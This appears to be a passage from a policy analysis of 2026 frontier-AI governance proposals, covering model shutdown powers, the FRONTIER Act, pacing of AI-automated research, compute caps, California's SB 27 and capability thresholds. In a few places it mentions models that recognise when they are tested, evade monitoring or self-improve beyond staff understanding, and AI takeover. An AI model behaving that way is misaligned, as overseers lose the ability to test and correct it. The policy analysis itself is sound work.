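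Another House bill, introduced on 23 July after the break-in at Hugging Face, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026), developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and the department could order them to use it. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) reports that the government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down.

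California's report of 18 November recommends emergency shutdown orders alongside independent testing and baseline standards for all AI companies. Each company would need a verified procedure for shutting its models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor's announcement does not define an emergency or set a standard of proof, so legislators would have to settle both.

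### Reviews without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, would require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

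The blueprint relies on other pressures, including annual audits and liability for severe harm. Khan notes that the blueprint states the liability rule as a single principle and never defines "severe risk", a term that several of its duties depend on.

Mark Warner, a Democrat and the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill in July that would also require companies to give the government access to a model but not to get its permission for release. The Secure A.I. Development Act would make developers give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. That minimum is $36.5 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford. King & Spalding's *From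 Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the NSA could offer guidance on its findings but could not make the company follow it.

Warner's July bill is unusual in defining a frontier model by ability. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would cover a dangerous model no matter how little computing power its developer had used.

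On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### One finding under six proposals

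Suppose an independent evaluator finds that a new model meaningfully helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, even with the company's filters on. The company is large enough that every proposal covers it, and it trained the model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has used the model in an attack, and the company plans to release it in two weeks.

| Proposal | Who could stop the model | On what proof | How soon |
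|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Significant catastrophic risk despite safeguards | No fixed time; temporary limits possible if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | After the evaluator's report and a court ruling |
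| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | As soon as the company receives the order |
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency, still to be defined | Immediately |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | CAISI could only report its findings | Never |
| Warner's July bill | Nobody | The NSA could only advise | Never |

Under Anthropic's June framework, the agency might have to wait until the model is released before acting, because the relevant violation concerns models "as deployed". Under the October draft, the company could presumably release the model on schedule unless the judge ruled within two weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the release could stop the day the evaluator reported, and the company would make its case afterwards. So the same evidence could lead to opposite results, depending on whether the model stays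 available during the dispute.

The two sides would probably argue most about the word "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. This wording requires the risk to be close, whereas in ordinary use a danger is imminent when the harm itself is about to happen. In this example nobody is known to be planning an attack, but a release in two weeks that would give millions of people access to the model could still qualify under the Act. The company would answer that this reading makes the word meaningless, because it would apply to almost any dangerous model that was about to go on sale. A court would decide what the definition means, but would probably defer to the Secretary on the science.

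Officials would also have to link the model's ability to a number of deaths or serious injuries. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people using Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet. Such a result would support the officials' case under the FRONTIER Act, which counts only assistance that is not publicly available, but it would not show that a novice could carry out the plan and kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. To show that, officials would need a risk model, and the company's experts would challenge its assumptions.

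The example assumes more than 10^26 FLOP because the FRONTIER Act's emergency power does not cover models below that threshold. Kaplan's disclosure implies that the power would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. The Act lets officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though developers need less computing power each year to reach the same capability.

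### A standard too high to use

The Next Web reports that safety advocates called Anthropic's October draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Their objection is strongest for slow or uncertain dangers, because by the time the government can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, someone may have copied the model or started work on a weapon.

In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding safety standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). Such standards could greatly reduce what officials have to prove. If a rule limited how much a model may improve novices' plans, officials would only have to prove that the model had exceeded the limit, and would not have to predict an attack. The groups also asked for mandatory independent audits and for examination of models before companies use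 them internally.

Defenders of a high standard can reply that blocking a company's main product is drastic and that officials will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic says much older models could have produced the software demonstration that led to the June export controls. These are good reasons to require strong evidence for an emergency order, but only if rules that are easier to apply handle ordinary failures. Anthropic's June framework includes such rules, since a missing evaluation could delay a release. The October draft is harder to defend because it reportedly lets the government block a model only in the most extreme cases.

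### Officials who misuse the power

A Secretary of Commerce who can block a model could use that power to punish a developer that had criticised the president, or to help a competitor. The bill requires the Secretary to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but not to follow that official's advice.

The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this. The Secretary would have to describe the danger in the order, send a copy to Congress within three days and publish any final order, with sensitive details removed. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act. That should stop them from repeating the June export controls on those grounds, though an official might avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as espionage.

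These protections work slowly. A court could lift a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. A mistaken order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June ban. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect companies better, but it could leave a dangerous model available for weeks. One option Anthropic outlined in June, temporary limits that lapse unless a court upholds them, is a sensible compromise if the court must rule within days.

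### Regulatory capture

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often by imposing costs that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot.

Suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered Congress detailed proposals, and Anthropic has even drafted a bill. Khan argues that the audits and evaluations OpenAI proposes could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier tier. The blueprint would also have CAISI develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. A regulator that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the people who know the technology best.

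The size limits partly answer the objection that the rules are meant to keep small rivals out. Under Anthropic's June framework, a start-up would have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research before the duties applied. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed evaluator only for companies with ten times that revenue, counted over three years. The costs would fall first on companies such as Anthropic, which makes that motive less plausible. But a well-funded rival with little revenue could still come under the June framework because of its research spending.

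Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. A company might support a power to block models because the conditions for using it are so strict that officials hardly ever will, and because the same law removes tougher state rules. The October draft fits this concern better than it fits Sacks's. The draft would also let companies pay their evaluators, as long as this did not affect the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's June framework had proposed stronger protections, including public ratings of evaluators and randomly assigning them in high-stakes cases.

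The FRONTIER Act would make evaluators disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because evaluators would compete to improve their methods and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed. But the bill would protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless they committed wilful misconduct. Most organisations might refuse the work without that protection, but it would make losing a licence the main penalty for a careless evaluation.

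### Overriding state law

A federal law could also cancel existing state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

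The FRONTIER Act's override of state law is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws such as consumer protection.

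*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The federal rules would also be stronger in some respects. SB 53 generally requires companies to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, while the FRONTIER Act would count both as critical incidents even if nobody is hurt. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and sue companies that break the federal rules.

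The FRONTIER Act's timing is a serious weakness. Khan warns that Congress could override state law before the federal system is ready. The Act gives companies at least a year to publish their federal frameworks but does not delay the override. For up to a year, developers might have neither a state nor a federal duty to maintain a public safety framework.

The federal override would put part of California's November recommendations at risk. It would cover mandatory independent testing, but it does not mention state shutdown orders. California could argue that it still had the power to issue those orders, although developers would probably argue that this power conflicted with the federal emergency procedure.

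In its letter, ARI asks Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. Anthropic said in its June framework that it would accept an override of state law only if federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals, and only for the subjects federal law covered. When the October draft appeared to go further, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

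### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and no later vote is known. No member of Congress is known to have introduced Anthropic's draft bill.

Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill that Cruz had blocked. Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee work would have to wait until after the November election. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

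California's legislature will be in session after that and already has AB 1 before it. But the state cannot order the kind of emergency shutdown its report recommends until legislators create that power.

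## Proposals to slow AI research done by AI

Officials would mostly use the proposed powers to block models just before their release. That may be too late to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. A model can start this work as soon as the developer's own staff have access to it. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it.

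In a hypothetical example, a developer takes six months to build a model that is good at AI research. That model helps build its successor in three months, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. All the later generations would arrive within three months of the second model, and three months is the normal interval between the reports on internal risk that California's SB 53 requires. Real research would probably hit a limit first, such as the computing power available for experiments. But even a few such generations could leave staff with a model that no outsider has tested and that they don't understand well enough to correct.

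In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Later proposals would limit a measured ability, the share of computing power a company uses for research, or how soon a new model may help build the next one.

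### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The most thorough outside attempt to measure AI-driven research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

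METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

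METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Whether AI caused the doubling matters more than the doubling itself, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

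Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if the assessment is right (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A company makes progress by using more training compute and by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three.

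Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much work. Cotra's estimate is four to nine times as much at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times now that researchers have used up the easiest improvements. Anthropic staff informally estimate that their productivity has risen about twelvefold, compared with about fourfold in the survey that accompanied Mythos Preview. The rough match between the staff's informal estimate and Cotra's figure is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation depends heavily on how much computing power for experiments matters.

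### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

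That is a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a faster way to do AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But Cotra says the redactions removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore interpret it differently, but they cannot examine it.

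The access did allow METR to compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of its own threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress because of automation. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

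METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. A threshold of two gives a company a lot of discretion when reasonable estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the company decides which one counts.

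Anthropic calls METR's arrangement "employee-like access". Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR had already been working at Anthropic for seven weeks when the White House accord of 29 September committed the company to outside evaluation, so the accord did not start the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, California's AB 1 would require embedded evaluators like METR and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

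### A limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November. Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token in a vast body of writing and code. They then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen:

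L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, in this case 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better prediction.

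OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, they might first have to develop a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

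A loss limit would have two advantages over an ordinary capability threshold. It could cover dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and staff can measure loss during training, before they start using the model for research.

In a reply on 4 December, Anthropic's Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. He said that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can manipulate it, and that limiting loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

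According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's models differ even more:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3's loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the difference between them to reinforcement learning.

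A limit on how low a model's loss can go would have missed most of OpenAI's progress for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set a little below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would probably have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. For example, suppose two developers' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one model divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Developers could fix this particular problem by dividing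 total loss by the number of characters and using a shared test set.

Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would give the correct token a probability of zero wherever a Z appeared, so its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. All three work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down.

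They also expect companies to keep finding better training methods while the limit is in force. A company could then apply all the unused methods at once and catch up quickly if the limit ended or the company broke it. They still support the proposal, because a temporary delay would give researchers more time and developers could improve the standard later. Pachocki did not say who would decide whether a company had crossed the limit.

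Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal also includes "other measurements", and he acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A score such as AECI would capture the gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses. But the wide range in METR's estimates suggests that companies and regulators would argue over how to calculate it, and a model's final score is available only after most of the training is over.

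The exchange made more information public. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, saying he was responding in kind. Anthropic has separately published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

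### A cap on computing power for research

A regulator could instead limit the inputs to research, which would avoid the need to measure its output. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that it uses to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company initially uses 64 percent of its computing power for this research and 19 percent to serve customers. Under the cap, the research share falls to about 20 percent and the customer share rises to 51 percent. The company's research would slow, but it could sell more of its existing AI services.

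In a summary of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. They think the delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use it to negotiate longer-lasting limits. A percentage cap also loosens as a company buys more chips, because 20 percent of twice the computing power equals 40 percent of the original.

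An audit would work as follows:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which jobs help make AI more capable, and the company estimates how much of its computing power is idle.
4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classified as not improving capabilities.
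5. An independent auditor checks the result.

A company could cheat by doing research on outside computers that do not appear in its logs, or by labeling capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen consider the basic audit too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with extra measures, even under that pressure. If they mean 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported a 15 percent share under a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than allowed. No developer is known to have tried the full audit, so the 6 percent figure is more a design goal than a measured accuracy.

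Classifying the work is also difficult because safety research can make a model more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest definition would count everything a developer does, but a cap based on it would also restrict safety work and services for customers.

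It is also uncertain whether the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model in which a developer could take it from customers instead. In the model, giving safety research some of the customers' computing power early on reduces a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. Cutting capability research as well reduces the chance by at most one more percentage point.

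Gan's results depend on assumptions about how much safety improves with more computing power, which nobody has measured well. They still challenge the AI Futures Project's approach, which moves much of the computing power from research to customers. Capping the computing power used for research might achieve less than setting a minimum for safety work, unless the extra time is useful for other things, such as writing laws or reaching an international agreement.

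### A wait before a model helps build the next

In his November outline for legislation, Amodei called for "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Staff and evaluators could use that time to look for dangerous behaviour, while researchers kept using the previous model.

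The effect of a wait depends on how quickly new models arrive. If a company needs 180 days to produce each generation, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 8 percent longer and a 90-day wait makes it 50 percent longer. If AI research later cuts the cycle to 20 days, the same waits make it 70 percent and 450 percent longer. The real slowdown would be smaller because work with the older model continues, but a wait would still slow research most when research is fastest. A cap on computing power would have a strong effect immediately.

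As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The shortest wait that Amodei suggested for everyone was 60 days. Anthropic may reasonably fear falling behind competitors if it waits that long alone, but 14 days leaves little time to examine a model that may recognise when people are testing it.

A waiting period also needs an audit. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could secretly use the new model for research on computers that nobody effectively monitors.

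Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

Delaying one large run by six weeks may set a company back by much less than that, because researchers can keep looking for better methods and use them when the run begins. The delay may still have been worthwhile if Anthropic used it to better protect the new model against theft.

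### California's SB 27

On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, the first major state bill that would turn these ideas into law (White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). It would cap research computing and impose a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that these limits would apply to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for such research.

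The company would also have to wait for a period after it last changed a frontier model's weights before using the model to automate its research. During the wait it could continue to train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill does not yet give the percentage or the length of the wait, so nobody can say how much it would slow development.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

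Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project advised one of the bill's sponsors and strongly support it. They hope it could provide as much as a year of extra time, though they call this quite optimistic. But they worry that companies could avoid both limits by doing research with models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which the bill exempts.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a new model just under the threshold would match a six-month-old model trained with about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore train a series of exempt models nearly as useful for research as the larger ones it had to set aside. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP makes this more plausible. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

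Their other main concern is that the limits may come too late. One of the group's forecasters estimates a 50% chance that an AI system will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the limits would start. Even the April start would be hard to meet for a bill introduced in December, because California laws normally take effect the January after they pass unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent.

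Independent verification of the reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the state would have no power to audit companies in the meantime. Each company could also choose how to count its computing operations, and a start-up could do research with a large developer's new model without waiting. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but legislators have yet to set the percentage.

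Some employees at the companies that SB 27 would restrict support it, including OpenAI's Jason Wolfe and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda. Another OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, worries about the percentage cap but supports other parts of the bill. Mowshowitz also supports the bill, but says he would not have endorsed a similar one a year earlier because he would have feared that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. Congress could override SB 27. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* notes that Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act could conflict with parts of California's proposals.

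### Whether rivals would slow down too

Anthropic's own measures leave OpenAI, Google and others free to overtake it. A law such as SB 27 would address this problem among the large American developers it covers, but it would not bind a Chinese developer that did not operate in California. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, China might gain the most powerful models first, and its developers might take less care. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get ahead.

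One reply is that the United States has enough computing power to slow down and still stay ahead of China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage in computing power at about nine to one. This advantage matters more as AI does more of the research, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments.

Dean and Larsen give a rough example of how the United States could cap AI research and still devote more computing power to it than China. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and uses 64 percent of it for research, while the United States has nine units and caps research at 20 percent. American developers would have 1.8 units for research, almost three times the 0.64 units available to Chinese developers.

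The advantage is less secure if China combines its developers' resources, an objection that Parrack also considers. If four American companies split the 1.8 units equally, each would have 0.45, less than a single Chinese project's 0.64. The ratio would also shrink if export controls failed and China obtained many more advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's answer includes stronger export controls and that he supports three bills on the subject.

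Slowing American companies could slow Chinese ones as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable methods to steal. This would slow companies that rely on copying the most. It would have much less effect on a developer that had automated its own research, which would be the most dangerous rival.

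The case for American limits is therefore stronger for a delay of some months than for an indefinite one. A longer delay would probably need an agreement with China, and each side would want to verify how the other was using its chips. Amodei has called for coordination with China on AI safety, and the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with Beijing. The two governments could use a hotline to warn each other about a dangerous model, but the hotline would not limit the research that produced the model.

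## How to turn a test result into a legal duty

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both rely on developers to assess dangerous abilities, but neither law names a test result that triggers a particular duty. To set such a trigger, a legislature would have to choose an ability and a threat, a test, how hard testers must try to elicit the ability, the score that triggers the duty, who tests and when, what the developer must then do, and how officials can revise the rule. The early choices limit what the later ones can achieve, because even the strictest duty won't apply to a dangerous model that the test misses.

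### The ability and the threat

A capability threshold often starts as a phrase such as "significantly helps novices make a biological weapon". To enforce it, officials need to know whom the model helps, to do what, and compared with what. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that companies' thresholds often don't make clear who the attacker is or what the model's help is compared with. If a threshold for cyberattacks doesn't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, a company could test only with novices and miss how much the model helps experts.

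Many companies also compare a new model with existing AI models rather than with what people can do without AI. Suppose each generation raises a novice's chance of success by five percentage points. No model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but after six generations the chance has risen by 30 points. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would show the total increase. OpenAI's framework does this, using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

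*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests checking whether different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model under the proposed wording. "Significantly helps" would probably fail that check. "Raises the share of novices who complete a specified procedure from 10 to 20 percent" would pass, but legislators would have to explain why they chose 20 percent rather than 15. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp boundary, so the law will treat some nearly identical models differently whatever figure it uses.

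### The test and its distance from real harm

Testers can't stage a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so they need a substitute. The easiest substitutes to run are the least like a real attack. A model can answer written questions in minutes, while a trial with people in a laboratory takes months.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of the second kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the samples did not know which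 group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), even though leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most procedures. Combining results across the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

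Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial doesn't show that such models are safe. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the models are now more than a year old. The choice of test also matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A legal threshold based on those tasks could cover a model that one based on finished laboratory work would not.

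Tests also become less useful for telling models apart as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench, so a duty tied to that test would soon apply to every leading model. Results can also depend on how the questions are worded. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system that runs existing test questions in their original form, in altered versions with the same intent, and in longer scenarios where the model acts as an agent. If the results differ widely, a legal threshold based on the original version means little.

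### How hard the testers try

Written tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice, but weak elicitation, such as poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time, makes a model look less capable than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability that leaves out these conditions is really a claim about a test configuration. It cites work by METR in which elicitation changed results on certain tasks much more than the choice of model version did.

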